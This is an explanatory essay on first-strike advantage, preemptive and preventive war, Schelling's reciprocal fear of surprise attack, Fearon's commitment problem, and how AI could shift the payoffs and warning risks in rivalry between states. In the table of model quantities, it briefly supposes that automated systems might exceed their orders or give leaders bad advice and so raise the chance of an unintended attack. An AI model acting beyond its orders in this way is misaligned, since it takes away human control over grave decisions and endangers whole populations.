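# First-strike advantage and the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in AI competition

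## Preemption, prevention and the advantage of striking first

The reciprocal fear of surprise attack can lead two armed rivals to fight even when both would prefer peace. Each may attack because it fears that the other, equally afraid, will attack first. The economist Thomas Schelling named the problem during the Cold War, when American strategists worried that a nuclear war could start this way. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), he asked whether two rational players could become victims of their expectations about each other. He developed the question further in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), beginning with the example of a burglary.

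A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, so the only reason either has to shoot is fear that the other will. The burglar may think the householder means to shoot, and so fire first. Or he may believe the householder doesn't want to shoot anyone, but still worry that the householder expects to be attacked and will fire in self-defence. The householder can reason the same way about the burglar, and each can go on to worry about what the other thinks he is thinking.

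The two sides don't have to be enemies. Schelling found the same structure in two business partners, each slightly tempted to run off with the joint funds and each aware that the other may suspect this. He built a payoff model to investigate a harder question, whether calm calculation can drive such a spiral or only nervousness can.

### Two motives for attacking early

A preemptive attack is launched because the attacker believes the other side is about to attack. A preventive attack is launched because the attacker expects the balance of power to worsen later. *Striking First* (2006), a RAND study for the US Air Force, distinguishes the preemptor, who wants to strike first rather than second, from the preventer, who wants to fight sooner rather than later. Its standard example of preemption is Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt, made in the belief that Israel's neighbours were about to attack.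 Its standard example of prevention is Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear facility, long before Iraq had a nuclear weapon.

| | Preemptive attack | Preventive attack |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker fears | A blow that the rival is about to land | A rival that will be stronger later and may then attack or dictate terms |
| How soon it expects the danger | Very soon; the rival seems to be preparing already | Later, often at a date nobody can fix |
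| How much time it has to decide | Very little | Enough to deliberate, unless an opportunity is closing |
| What would remove the motive | Good evidence that no attack is coming, or forces that could take the blow and still answer it | A halt to the shift in power, or a reliable promise about how the rival will use its later strength |

The two motives also call for different kinds of intelligence. A government that fears an imminent attack has to assess weapons that already exist, which is difficult but possible. Judging the enemy's intentions is harder, because visible preparations do not prove that it has committed to striking. A government considering preventive war has to forecast weapons that nobody has built, and it usually judges intentions from general traits such as the rival's ideology or type of regime. It need not believe that the rival will attack. RAND observes that the mere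 possibility may be enough if the expected damage is great.

Openness can do a lot to discourage preemption. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed "open skies", a scheme for aerial inspection, and Schelling concluded from it that a side planning no attack should want its enemy to see that. Inspecting today's airfields does little to reassure a government worried about its rival's factories ten years from now. If the feared attack is still far off, a government considering preemption can also wait, and preempt later if the situation hasn't improved. Waiting doesn't reassure a government considering a preventive attack, because it fears what will happen as time passes.

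Gray's *The Implications of Preemptive and Preventive War Doctrines* (2007) calls an attack preemptive only if the enemy has already decided on war, its assault is under way or very credibly imminent, and the attacker has no real choice left. Preventive war, by contrast, is a "war of discretion". The US Defense Department's definition at the time was similarly strict and required incontrovertible evidence. RAND considers such definitions too narrow for most analysis, and it is surely right for the study of mutual fear. Suppose a householder shoots a burglar who was only reaching for the door. This is not preemption on Gray's definition, because no attack was coming, but a definition based on the householder's belief would count it as mistaken preemption, which is what a study of mutual fear needs to explain. Under this wider definition, calling an attack "preemptive" no longer implies that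 it was justified.

Some cases combine preventive and preemptive motives. The Osirak raid answered a long-term threat, but Israel's leaders thought they had to act at once because they would soon lose the chance to stop it. Germany in 1914 feared Russia's future growth and, once the July crisis had begun, also feared falling behind in the opening moves of the war. Powell (2006) argues that preventive war and preemptive attack share the same basic mechanism, which is that states cannot make promises their rivals can trust. The distinction still matters for policy, because a measure that reduces the fear of an imminent attack may do nothing to reduce the fear of a rival growing stronger.

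### What rewards the first blow

First-strike advantage is how much better a side's prospects are if it attacks first than if it is attacked first. A country may be far better off as attacker than as victim and still prefer peace to either, and Schelling's problem exists only because both can be true. This narrow sense of the term is the one that matters for mutual fear, but RAND also uses it for the benefit of fighting a preventive war early, and admits in a footnote that the label is then something of a misnomer.

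Second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with unacceptable force after absorbing an attack, does most to remove the advantage of striking first. Schelling distinguished a balance in which either side can obliterate the other from one in which both can do so no matter who strikes first. Only the second is stable. The number of weapons is therefore a poor measure of safety. By his reckoning, 200 bombers that are safe from attack may be worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving one.

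Schelling used a simple model of a missile duel to show how ordinary ideas about disarmament can fail. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles to survive an attack in order to deter it, and each enemy missile has an even chance of destroying the missile it targets. If the country starts with 200, the enemy must fire about 200 to leave it with 100. If it starts with 400, the enemy needs about 800, two for every target. If it starts with 800, the enemy needs about 2,400. Larger equal arsenals can thus be more stable than small ones, because the numerical lead needed for a disarming strike, one that destroys or disables the victim's means of retaliation, grows faster than the arsenal itself. Schelling thought the model much too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races.

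The calculation also depends on an assumption he put in a footnote, that the attacker cannot see between salvos which missiles it has already destroyed. If it could, it would aim each new salvo only at the survivors and, at the same odds, would need about 1,400 missiles against the 800 instead of 2,400. Better surveillance can therefore greatly reduce the number of missiles needed for a first strike, even if the missiles themselves are no better.

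Offense dominance differs from first-strike advantage. It is a state of technology in which attacking is easier or cheaper than defending, and it does not by itself mean that the first attacker wins. Schelling's example was the revolver of the Old West, the "equalizer". Nobody had a good defense against a bullet, so offense was dominant in every gunfight. Either man could kill the other, but it was not assured that both would die, so each had a reason to draw first. If both men were certain to live long enough to shoot back with steady aim, the gun would be just as deadly and the defense against it just as poor, but neither man would gain by shooting first.

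Striking first is an advantage only if it weakens the other side's ability to respond, which can also happen where defence is stronger than attack. For example, two armies might each be able to hold their border against any attack once mobilised, but need a week to mobilise. A surprise attack during that week might decide the war.

Much of the literature runs the two ideas together. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the formal theory, write of a "first-strike (offensive) advantage" and hold that preemptive war requires a technology that favours the offence. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera keeps them apart, listing first-strike advantage as one of several causes of war that easy conquest helps to explain. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, makes the most useful cut, by separating three things that people may mean by an offensive advantage:

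- A side's odds of winning are better if it attacks than if it defends.
- The costs of fighting are lower for the attacker, with the odds unchanged.
- Wars end more often in total victory or total defeat, and less often in stalemate.

Of the advantages an attacker might have, only better odds of winning by attacking can make every peaceful settlement unenforceable. Cheaper attack shrinks the bargaining range, the set of peaceful divisions that neither side would gain by attacking to change, but does not create a problem of trust on its own. More decisive wars may even make governments more careful, since a state that cares above all about survival has more to lose. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* also casts doubt on the usual view. It models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Their welfare is highest when defence is strong, falls as attack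 gets easier, and past some point rises again. So even if AI favours the attacker, little would follow about whether a state gains by attacking first.

### Knowledge and promises

Peace may fail even when both sides want it, if their wish for peace is not common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end, which is a stronger condition than both sides knowing it. The householder and the burglar may each know that the other wants to part in peace, but if the burglar doubts that the householder knows he wants this, he still has a reason to be afraid. Schelling said that if two such people could talk and check each other's understanding, they could agree not to shoot, and neither would have an incentive to cheat, provided that the risk of an irrational shot was low enough and plain to both.

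The second term is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one or both would gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. Fearon's example also has two armed men, but their preferences differ from those of the earlier pair. Each of his gunslingers would most like to shoot the other in the back at no risk to himself, but would rather live in peace than fight an open duel. Both would therefore prefer an agreement to leave each other alone over a duel, but without a sheriff, neither can convince the other that he will keep it. The prospect of a long future together often helps in trade or friendship, but it doesn't help here because the first betrayal may kill the only person who could punish it.

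Perfect information would reassure the householder that the burglar wants to go home, but it would confirm to each gunslinger that the other wants a clear shot at him and that he is right to be on guard.

### Why AI raises the question

AI could affect the advantage of striking first in at least three ways. Systems that find flaws in software might let an attacker disable the networks a victim would use to detect an attack or order a reply. Systems that search sensor data might locate forces that now survive by hiding. Schelling welcomed the missile submarine because a country whose missiles could not be found did not need to fire them first for fear of losing them. Finally, if AI systems act faster than people can, there might be less time to check whether an alarm is real.

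These are possibilities, and the evidence for them is uneven. Cyber capability is the most advanced of the three. In "Path to Astra" (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capability, the top of the company's own scale. The rating concerns skill at attack, but first-strike advantage depends on a separate question, whether the side that hacks first would escape a damaging reply.

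A government may also have a preventive motive to attack if it expects a rival's lead in AI to grow into a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to let the rival impose its will on all others. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The essay calls the danger "pre-emptive war", but an attack to stop a rival from building superintelligence would usually be called preventive, because the attacker fears the power the rival would have later. If the attacker thought it had only days left to act, the case would begin to resemble Osirak.

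Full information would remove some of these dangers but not others. Baliga and Sjöström trace preemptive war driven by fear to a first-strike advantage combined with incomplete information, where peaceful states attack because they cannot tell a peaceful rival from an aggressive one. Fearon shows that even states that understand each other's motives perfectly may be unable to trust a bargain if striking first brings a large enough advantage or if power is going to shift. Hotlines, inspections and better warning address the lack of information, but they help much less when a first strike really would disarm the victim. Preventing war then requires forces that can survive the strike, or somebody able to enforce the peace.

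## Schelling's model of mutual fear

Schelling called the way mutual suspicion might reinforce itself a "multiplier" effect. He first tried to model it by assigning a separate probability to each suspicion in the householder's chain, one for the chance that the burglar simply prefers to shoot, another for the chance that the burglar thinks the householder does, and so on. He gave this up because nothing connected the probabilities. Each had to be guessed separately, and the series could continue only as long as someone kept guessing. He needed a model in which a few known quantities would determine all the later suspicions.

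### Payoffs and a known risk of attack

In Schelling's model, two countries, here called North and South, each get 1 if there is peace and 0 if both attack at the same time. If only one attacks, it gets h and the other gets −h. In his main example h is 0.5, so a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace.

If North expects South to hold back, North does better by holding back too, since a payoff of 1 beats 0.5. If North expects an attack, it does better by attacking, since 0 beats −0.5. Peace and war are therefore both equilibria. Schelling assumed that two players who both see that peace is best for each of them will choose it, which he thought a fairly modest demand on their rationality. He granted that this assumption becomes doubtful when a successful surprise is worth nearly as much as peace, because somebody may then attack to be safe.

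Schelling then supposed that a country that has chosen peace may attack anyway, with probability P. He left the cause open. The leader might be irrational, somebody might launch the bombers by mistake, or the assumed payoffs might be wrong and the country might prefer a surprise attack to peace. Each country has its own P, and both values are common knowledge. Later theorists added private doubts about the other side's payoffs, which make peace more fragile.

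Suppose P is 0.2 for both countries and h is 0.5. If both choose peace, there is a 64 per cent chance (0.8 × 0.8) that neither attacks, which is worth 1. There is a 16 per cent chance that only North attacks and an equal chance that only South does, so each country's possible gain and loss cancel out, and choosing peace is worth 0.64. If North attacks deliberately, it has an 80 per cent chance of catching South off guard, which is worth 0.5, and otherwise it meets an attack already under way, which is worth 0. Attacking is therefore worth 0.4, so both countries choose peace.

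At P = 0.8 there is only a 4 per cent chance that neither attacks, so choosing peace is worth 0.04. A deliberate attack is worth 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. Each country does better by attacking, whatever the other chooses, so both attack and end up with 0, although each would have had 0.04 if both had chosen peace. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

| Chance of attacking after choosing peace | Value of choosing peace, if the other does too | Value of attacking, if the other chooses peace | Result |
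|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for both | 0.64 | 0.40 | Both choose peace |
| 0.8 for both | 0.04 | 0.10 | Both attack |
| 0.2 for North, 0.8 for South | North −0.14, South 0.46 | North 0.10, South 0.40 | North attacks in self-defence, and South attacks because it knows that North will |

In the uneven case, South is the dangerous country, but it prefers peace when it acts on calculation. It attacks because it sees that its own unreliability leaves North no better choice than to strike.

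### Where the limit lies

The point at which peace breaks down follows from a short calculation. If North has chosen peace but attacks by mistake, its choice has made no difference, so only the cases in which North really does hold back matter. In those cases holding back is worth 1 if South holds back too and −h if South attacks. Attacking is worth h if South holds back and 0 if South attacks. With P as the chance that South attacks, North should hold back if

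(1 − P) − Ph > (1 − P)h

The right-hand side multiplies out to h − Ph. Adding Ph to both sides leaves 1 − P > h, or

P < 1 − h

If h is 0.5, North keeps the peace as long as the chance of an attack by South is below 50 per cent. If h is 0.95, that chance must be below 5 per cent.

The 50 per cent limit depends heavily on the assumption that the victim loses exactly what the attacker gains. In a footnote, Schelling gave a more general rule. North will hold back only if the odds of being attacked, P/(1 − P), are lower than the loss from wrongly attacking divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. In the basic example both losses are 0.5, so North can tolerate anything up to even odds. If the victim of a successful surprise attack lost 5 instead of 0.5, the ratio would be one to ten, and North would attack once the risk passed about 9 per cent. A country that stands to lose its entire means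 of retaliation could be in that position even if the attacker gained little.

### Why known risks do not compound

Schelling found that these risks do not build on each other, even when each side also considers the other's fear. A 20 per cent risk from South is too small to make North attack. South can work this out, so it knows that North will not attack out of fear, and only North's own 20 per cent risk remains. The chance of attack therefore stays where it was. If the basic risk is above the limit, North is certain to attack because of that risk alone, and further layers of suspicion add nothing.

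Accounts that treat the model as a proof of the spiral leave out this result. It also means that when two countries are equal, only the larger of their risks determines whether peace holds. If South's P is over the limit, peace fails whether North's is zero or nearly one. The change at the limit is abrupt. If North's P stays at 0.2 and South's rises to 0.5, peace is still worth 0.25 to North and 0.55 to South. If South's P rises any further, both get 0.

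Schelling checked the result with a second game, in which the countries take turns choosing whether to attack or wait, and each turn represents one more round of "he thinks I think". The extra rounds of suspicion again made no difference, but the extra chances for an accident did. If every turn carries a 1 per cent risk of an irrational attack, the total risk passes 50 per cent by the 69th turn. A country that can see that many turns ahead will attack at its first opportunity. A long crisis can therefore be more dangerous than a short one, even if the risk on any single day is small.

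The result assumes that the countries choose peace whenever it is best for both. Once North has some doubt about South's choice, the basic risk matters even below the limit. Known risks don't multiply by themselves, but the higher they are, the less doubt it takes to make North attack. At h = 0.5 and P = 0.2, North would attack only if it saw more than a 37.5 per cent chance that South had deliberately chosen war. At P = 0.45, a chance of about 9 per cent would be enough.

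### Nerves, votes and warning systems

Fright may make the householder on the stairs more likely to shoot, without any calculation on his part. The burglar sees this and becomes frightened too, which frightens the householder further. Schelling described this with a pair of equations in which each man's nervousness depends on the other's. In a simple version, each man has a 5 per cent chance of shooting, plus half of whatever chance he sees in the other. Each round of fear adds less than the last, and both men end up with a 10 per cent chance of shooting. If each adds four-fifths of the other's chance instead of half, they end up at 25 per cent. If each adds all of it, the chance keeps rising until somebody shoots.

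The spiral appears here because each man responds to danger by becoming somewhat more likely to shoot. Schelling asked how a rational player could do that, since a rational player either decides to attack or decides not to. One of his answers was a government that decides by vote. If its members have different thresholds for war and attendance is partly a matter of luck, a rise in the enemy's threat makes a majority for attack more likely.

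His other answer was a warning system that makes mistakes. A radar operator can take an attacking aircraft for a seagull and do nothing, or take a seagull for an aircraft and set off a "retaliation" against a country that has not attacked. More money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but for a given system, the people who set the rules have to trade one against the other. If they require less evidence before responding, they miss fewer attacks but launch more of their own by mistake.

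Schelling wrote R for the warning system's reliability, the chance that it detects an attack in time to prevent surprise, and B for the chance that a country attacks on a false alarm. B rises with R. He wrote A for the basic risk of an irrational attack, so a country's total chance of attacking when it shouldn't is P = A + B − AB. An attacker gains the advantage of surprise only if the victim's warning system fails, so the value of attacking a country that is holding back falls from h to (1 − R)h.

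Each country has to choose how sensitive to make its system. Extra sensitivity helps if the rival attacks but does harm otherwise, so the best setting depends on how likely an attack is. As an attack becomes more likely, missing one matters more relative to a false alarm, and the country lowers its standard of evidence. That raises its own B, which is part of the danger its rival faces, and gives the rival the same reason to lower its standard. Mutual fear can therefore increase the danger to both countries even if neither government panics.

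Some invented numbers make the process easier to follow. Let h be 0.5, and let each country choose between two settings.

| Setting | Share of attacks detected in time | Chance of attacking on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 50% | 1% |
| Sensitive | 90% | 5% |

A country whose rival is on the cautious setting does better to switch to the sensitive one once the rival's total chance of attacking exceeds about 13.0 per cent. Suppose the basic risk is 12 per cent on each side. With both on the cautious setting, each country's total chance of attacking is 12.9 per cent, so neither switches. Then a political scare raises North's basic risk to 13 per cent and its total to 13.9. South switches, which raises its own total to 16.4 per cent, enough to make North switch as well. When the scare ends and North's basic risk falls back to 12 per cent, both countries stay on the sensitive setting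 because each still faces a 16.4 per cent chance of attack from the other. Although both countries want the same things as before, the chance that at least one of them attacks has risen from about 24 per cent to 30.

Schelling noted that such a system may have more than one resting point, in which case the outcome depends on where the countries start and what shocks they suffer. He also found an opposing effect. If South's warning improves, a mistaken attack by North is less likely to catch South unprepared, so false alarms would do North more harm and North has a reason to be more careful. In the example, North's threshold for switching rises to 16.0 per cent once South has switched, but South's extra false alarms narrowly outweigh this effect.

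### A promise that nobody can check

Both countries in the example would be better off if they returned to the cautious setting together. Schelling concluded that if they were identical and had to have identical systems, they would do better still with no warning system. This holds only while h is below 1, because otherwise some risk of detection is needed to keep a surprise attack from being worth more than peace. Without an agreement, each country chooses the sensitive setting for its own protection and ignores the danger this creates for the other. Schelling compared them to two producers who each ignore the costs they impose on their neighbours.

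An agreement is hard to enforce because inspectors can count radar stations but can't see how a government will interpret the signals. A system's sensitivity depends on how long its operators would wait to be sure and what risks their leaders would accept in an emergency. Even an honest government may not know this in advance. A broken agreement is also very hard to punish, because a breach that has any effect leads to war, after which no court could award damages. A government may not even be able to open the talks properly, since it would have to admit that it might attack irrationally.

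A country that also has to watch for a third enemy has less reason to lower its guard, although any two members of a larger group can still gain by taking each other's fear of false alarms into account. Schelling compared them to two armed watchmen patrolling the same building in the dark. Each needs to be quick enough to stop a burglar, but both would be safer if they could agree to be a little slower to shoot. He credited Arthur Lee Burns, of the Australian National University, with the idea that a third party might provoke a war between two others by an act they could not trace.

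If governments can't verify each other's rules, they may have to work on things they can observe. They can spend more on warning systems that produce fewer false alarms at the same level of detection, and the richer side may find it worthwhile to pay for the other's system. They can also limit their own forces' ability to attack by surprise.

### What a country gains by limiting surprise

Let Q be the probability that an attack on a country that is holding back actually achieves surprise. If it fails, both sides are at war on equal terms and get 0. The expected value of a surprise attack is then Qh, and its expected cost to the victim is −Qh. If Q is the same on both sides, the earlier calculation gives

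P < 1 − Qh

Suppose h is 0.5 and P is 0.6, which is rather high, for both countries. When surprise is certain to succeed, Q is 1 and the limit is 0.5. Choosing peace is worth 0.16 and attacking is worth 0.2, so both attack and both get 0. If Q falls to 0.7, the limit rises to 0.65. Peace is still worth 0.16, but attacking is worth only 0.14, so both countries keep the peace. Each gains 0.16 because both have become worse at surprise attack. Any Q below 0.8 would also keep the peace.

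One country can sometimes achieve this alone by reducing its own Q further. If South keeps a Q of 1 and the payoffs stay the same, peace returns once North's Q is below 0.5. At 0.4, peace is worth about 0.09 to North and 0.23 to South. North gets less than South, but still more than the 0 it would have got as a fully capable attacker. Schelling illustrated the general idea with two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because they can't do business until both have one.

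Limiting one's own capacity for surprise attack reduces the other country's fear only if that country can see the limitation. If North secretly removes its capacity, South still expects a surprise attack and acts accordingly. Schelling therefore wrote of blunting one's capacity "in a visible way". This is hard when the same weapon or skill has other uses that its owner wants to keep.

### Where the idea of stability came from

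The historian Benjamin Wilson argued in 2019 that Schelling took his idea of stability from Keynesian economics. Schelling had trained in the 1940s in modelling national economies, and he published a textbook on the subject in 1951. In such models, one person's spending becomes another's income, and that person spends part of it in turn, so a small initial change can have a larger total effect. The economy settles down if each round is smaller than the last. Schelling's warning-system model has the same form, with alarm in place of income. He also used the economists' graphical test, in which the way two curves cross determines whether a disturbance dies out. Wilson complained that several scholars had summarised the 1958 paper as a study of the prisoner's dilemma and overlooked this half of it.

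Wilson argued that the concept of stability came from a technique Schelling already knew, and not, as strategists usually said, from the logic of nuclear deterrence itself. In his view, Schelling's colleagues adopted it because it justified nuclear deployments they already favoured. They ignored some of the model's implications, such as the recommendation to abolish warning systems. That was completely at odds with accepted wisdom at RAND, where protecting the bomber force was an established cause.

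Wilson broadened this criticism in a book, *Strange Stability*, and summarised it in a Harvard Gazette interview, *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren’t peacemakers we thought they were* (2025). He said that strategists applied the concept of stability flexibly and sometimes inconsistently, and that the leading arms-control scientists had close ties to military institutions and weapons contractors. They rejected disarmament partly on the grounds that the first country to rearm would gain a large advantage. Wilson observed that this argument was also convenient for the research organisations they represented.

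Wilson's account of the idea's origin doesn't change the limit P < 1 − h, but it does expose a problem with the word "stability". In the warning-system model, a stable equilibrium is one to which the two countries return after a disturbance. It need not be safe. For example, the two countries stuck on the sensitive setting are in a stable equilibrium with a 30 per cent chance of war. Schelling warned against confusing this with stability in the simpler game, where it means that both sides prefer peace. Later strategists used the same word for a balance of forces that could survive a first strike, and by then it had come to suggest safety.

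The dynamic version of the model also borrows an assumption from economics that suits markets better than rival governments. Each country takes the other's risk of attack as given, as a small firm takes the market price as given, and doesn't consider how its own alert will change that risk. With only two countries, each would surely notice its effect on the other. Schelling recognized this problem and showed that the same equilibrium can appear when each country knows how the other's system works but can't see its setting, so the result doesn't depend on short-sightedness alone. A government that anticipated its rival's reaction and could show its own restraint might still do better than the model predicts.

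Gavin (2026), in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, objects to how Schelling and others used the idea. Analysts now judge cyber capabilities and AI by whether they are "stabilizing", although the term has never had an agreed definition. Gavin also cites advice from Schelling that conflicted with the idea. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, Schelling sent President Kennedy a memo recommending that any use of nuclear weapons aim to raise the risk the Soviet Union faced, with the destruction of targets only incidental. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, objected that each side would answer with a larger strike until one decided to use the advantage of going first. In the model's terms, Schelling proposed to frighten the Soviet Union by raising P, and Nitze feared that P would pass the limit.

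### What AI could change in the model

Schelling wrote about bombers and radar, so applying his model to AI takes some interpretation. The model indicates whether a change would make a first strike more or less likely, but it provides no way to measure how large the change is.

| Quantity | How AI could weaken peace | How AI could strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| h, the value of a successful surprise compared with peace | Raise it, by making a surprise blow more disabling and the attacker's losses smaller | Lower it, by helping the victim recover and answer |
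| P, the chance of an attack by a country that has chosen peace | Raise it, if automated systems exceed their orders or give leaders bad advice | Lower it, if automated checks catch errors and unauthorised launches |
| Q, the chance that an attack achieves surprise | Raise it, by finding hidden forces or unrepaired flaws in software | Lower it, if defenders find the flaws or detect the preparations first |
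| Warning accuracy | Reduce it, if an enemy can feed the system false evidence | Improve it, by telling aircraft from seagulls more reliably |

Changes in different rows can offset each other. With P at 0.4, h at 0.5 and surprise certain, the limit is 0.5 and peace holds. If AI raises h to 0.7, the limit falls to 0.3 and both countries attack. Better detection that cut Q to 0.8 would bring the limit back above P, to 0.44. A forecast that considers only the attacker's new tools, or only the defender's, could therefore get the direction of the change wrong.

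Schelling found that a better warning system can make both countries worse off, even if it gives fewer false alarms at every level of detection. Suppose new software cuts the false alarms in the earlier example from 1 per cent to 0.8 on the cautious setting, and from 5 per cent to 3 on the sensitive one. The sensitive setting now carries so much less risk of a false alarm that both countries switch to it even without a scare. Each country's chance of attacking on a false alarm rises from 1 per cent to 3, and the chance that at least one of them attacks rises from 24 per cent to 27. To benefit from the better software, they would have to agree to stay on the cautious setting, and neither could check that the other had done so.

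The model has no variable for speed, but the game of alternating turns gives some idea of its effect. If automated systems make many more decisions during a crisis, and the risk of error in each stays the same, the total risk rises. Faster systems would have to be more reliable at each decision to keep P from rising.

As h approaches 1, the limit on P shrinks towards zero, and peace depends on near-perfect control on both sides. If h exceeds 1 and surprise is sure to succeed, each country would rather attack an unprepared rival than live in peace with it, so it would attack even if P were zero and it knew the other side meant to hold back.

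## Why full information may not prevent a first strike

Fearon's two gunslingers already know each other's motives, so more talk would give them no reason to trust a truce. Schelling's two countries are in the same position if each prefers a successful surprise attack to peace.

The prospect of future dealings doesn't stop the gunslingers from shooting first, since a dead man can't retaliate, but states are harder to destroy. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, counted 104 interstate wars between 1816 and 1991, of which 67 ended without total military victory for one side. Fearon's point about repetition therefore applies to a first strike that would leave the victim unable to retaliate, and much less to one that would only put it at a disadvantage early in the war.

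### When no deal can hold

Both sides lose something in a war, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon illustrates this with two people dividing $100. Either can start a fight that costs each person $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each on average, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better for both than fighting.

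Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1. Let p be A's chance of winning a war, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of war to A and B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If a deal gives A a share x and B the rest, both prefer it to war as long as x lies between p − c_A and p + c_B. The width of this bargaining range is c_A + c_B. The costs are relative to the value of winning, so the same damage counts for less when more is at stake.

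Now suppose it matters who attacks first. Let p_f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and p_s its chance if it strikes second. A will keep the deal only if its share is worth more than p_f − c_A. B wins with probability 1 − p_s if it strikes first, so B wants more than 1 − p_s − c_B for itself, which leaves less than p_s + c_B for A. A stable deal therefore has to satisfy

p_f − c_A < x < p_s + c_B

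and there is no such deal if

p_f − p_s > c_A + c_B

Let p_f be 0.7 and p_s be 0.4. If war costs each side 0.1, A will accept no less than 0.6 and B will concede no more than 0.5, so no division is stable. If war costs each side 0.2, any share for A between 0.5 and 0.6 is stable. The table gives the payoffs when the states have agreed on 0.55 for A and 0.45 for B, assuming A would win with probability 0.55 if both attacked at once.

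| | A and B, if war costs each 0.1 | A and B, if war costs each 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.55 and 0.45 |
| A strikes first | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.50 and 0.10 |
| B strikes first | 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.20 and 0.40 |
| Both attack at once | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.35 and 0.25 |

At the lower cost, each state does better by attacking, whatever the other does, and they end up with 0.45 and 0.35, although the deal would have given both more. At the higher cost, neither state gains by attacking if the other keeps the deal, but each should still attack if it expects the other to. This is Schelling's problem again, in which peace depends on what each state expects the other to do. Fearon thought it farfetched that two states would fail to solve this version by talking if coordination were the only difficulty.

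Even in the worse case, there are deals that both states prefer to war. Powell stresses this in *War as a Commitment Problem* because readers of Fearon can easily miss it. The states could, for example, hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the damage of fighting. Powell compares this to a contract dispute in which both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a lawsuit. Arbitration only works if the loser can't ignore the ruling and sue anyway, and states usually have nobody to enforce a ruling.

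Since p_f − p_s is at most 1, a stable deal always exists if the combined costs of war exceed the value of the whole prize. In Fearon's terms, secure retaliation keeps the peace by raising the costs above that value. A disarming strike would undermine this by improving the attacker's odds and sparing it the retaliation that made war so destructive.

### Three meanings of an offensive advantage

The gap between p_f and p_s is a difference in the chance of winning. Fearon's other two advantages, smaller losses for the attacker and more decisive wars, do not create a commitment problem, as a simple numerical example shows.

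Suppose A wins with probability 0.55 whoever starts the war, and each state's losses from the war are 0.05 if it attacks and 0.3 if it is attacked. Each compares the deal with what it could get by attacking, so A wants a share of at least 0.5 and B will let it have up to 0.6. If the attacker's losses were 0.2, the range would be 0.35 to 0.75. The smaller losses make the range much narrower, but some stable deal remains as long as the attacker has any losses.

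More extreme war outcomes can widen the range of deals that both states prefer to fighting. Suppose war costs nothing to fight and each state values a share of the prize at the square root of that share, so the first half is worth more to it than the second. A war that gave each side an even chance of everything or nothing would then be worth 0.5 to each. A guaranteed quarter of the prize is worth the same, so each state would accept any deal that gave it more than a quarter. If war always ended in an even split, neither would accept less than half.

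The literature often combines these meanings. Fearon (1997), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, summarises an influential argument by the political scientist Robert Jervis about conditions that make attack both "less costly and more effective". Other scholars compare what the attacker and the defender must each spend on their forces. These prices can affect the odds of winning, because a state may buy more attacking forces if they are cheap. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* avoids the difficulty by defining offensive advantage as the attacker's better chance of winning at a fixed level of arms.

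AI would therefore not give fully informed rivals a reason to strike first merely by making attacks cheaper. Suppose software lets a state break into its rival's networks at a tenth of the former cost. If the state is equally likely to win the wider conflict whether it strikes first or second, there is still a settlement that neither side could improve on by attacking. *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) mentions the possible first-move advantages of cyber weapons among the concerns in current policy debates. Evidence for such an advantage would have to show that the side that moves first is more likely to win. The number or price of successful intrusions would not be enough to establish this.

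Lower costs still matter if striking first already improves the odds. In the table, the odds are the same on both sides, and a fall in the cost of war from 0.2 to 0.1 makes every deal unstable. An AI system that lowered the attacker's cost of war could therefore be dangerous in combination with another technology that gave an advantage to whoever struck first.

### Why the extreme case may be rare

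Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage is often large enough to make attack the best choice whatever the rival does. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first, but they did not reason that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. They had lived at peace with the same military technology before that month. Striking first also had political disadvantages, which they weighed until the end of the crisis.

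A long peace with existing weapons is weaker evidence that peace will last if the weapons change suddenly. If a new capability raised p_f − p_s from 0.1 to 0.3 within a year, a deal that had held for decades could become unstable, though leaders might not notice the change or believe in it enough to act.

Surprise is also less decisive in war than in a duel. Leventoğlu and Slantchev point out that the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 both achieved surprise without deciding the war. Governments have often been too optimistic about attack. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* lists the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Iraqi invasion of Iran in 1980 among the wars that were supposed to be short. Better information could correct a government's overestimate of the value of striking first, but it would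 only confirm the advantage where one exists.

Fearon thought it more plausible that a moderate first-strike advantage makes other causes of war worse. If war costs each side 0.2 and the order of attack doesn't matter, A's stable share in the example runs from 0.35 to 0.75. A first-strike gap of 0.3 shrinks this range to between 0.5 and 0.6. A settlement could be almost 0.2 away from the midpoint of 0.55 and remain stable in the first case, but it would have to be within 0.05 in the second. War is then more likely when the disputed good is hard to divide or each side is unsure what the other will accept. Fearon believed this happened in 1914, when a few signals of resolve were enough to commit both sides.

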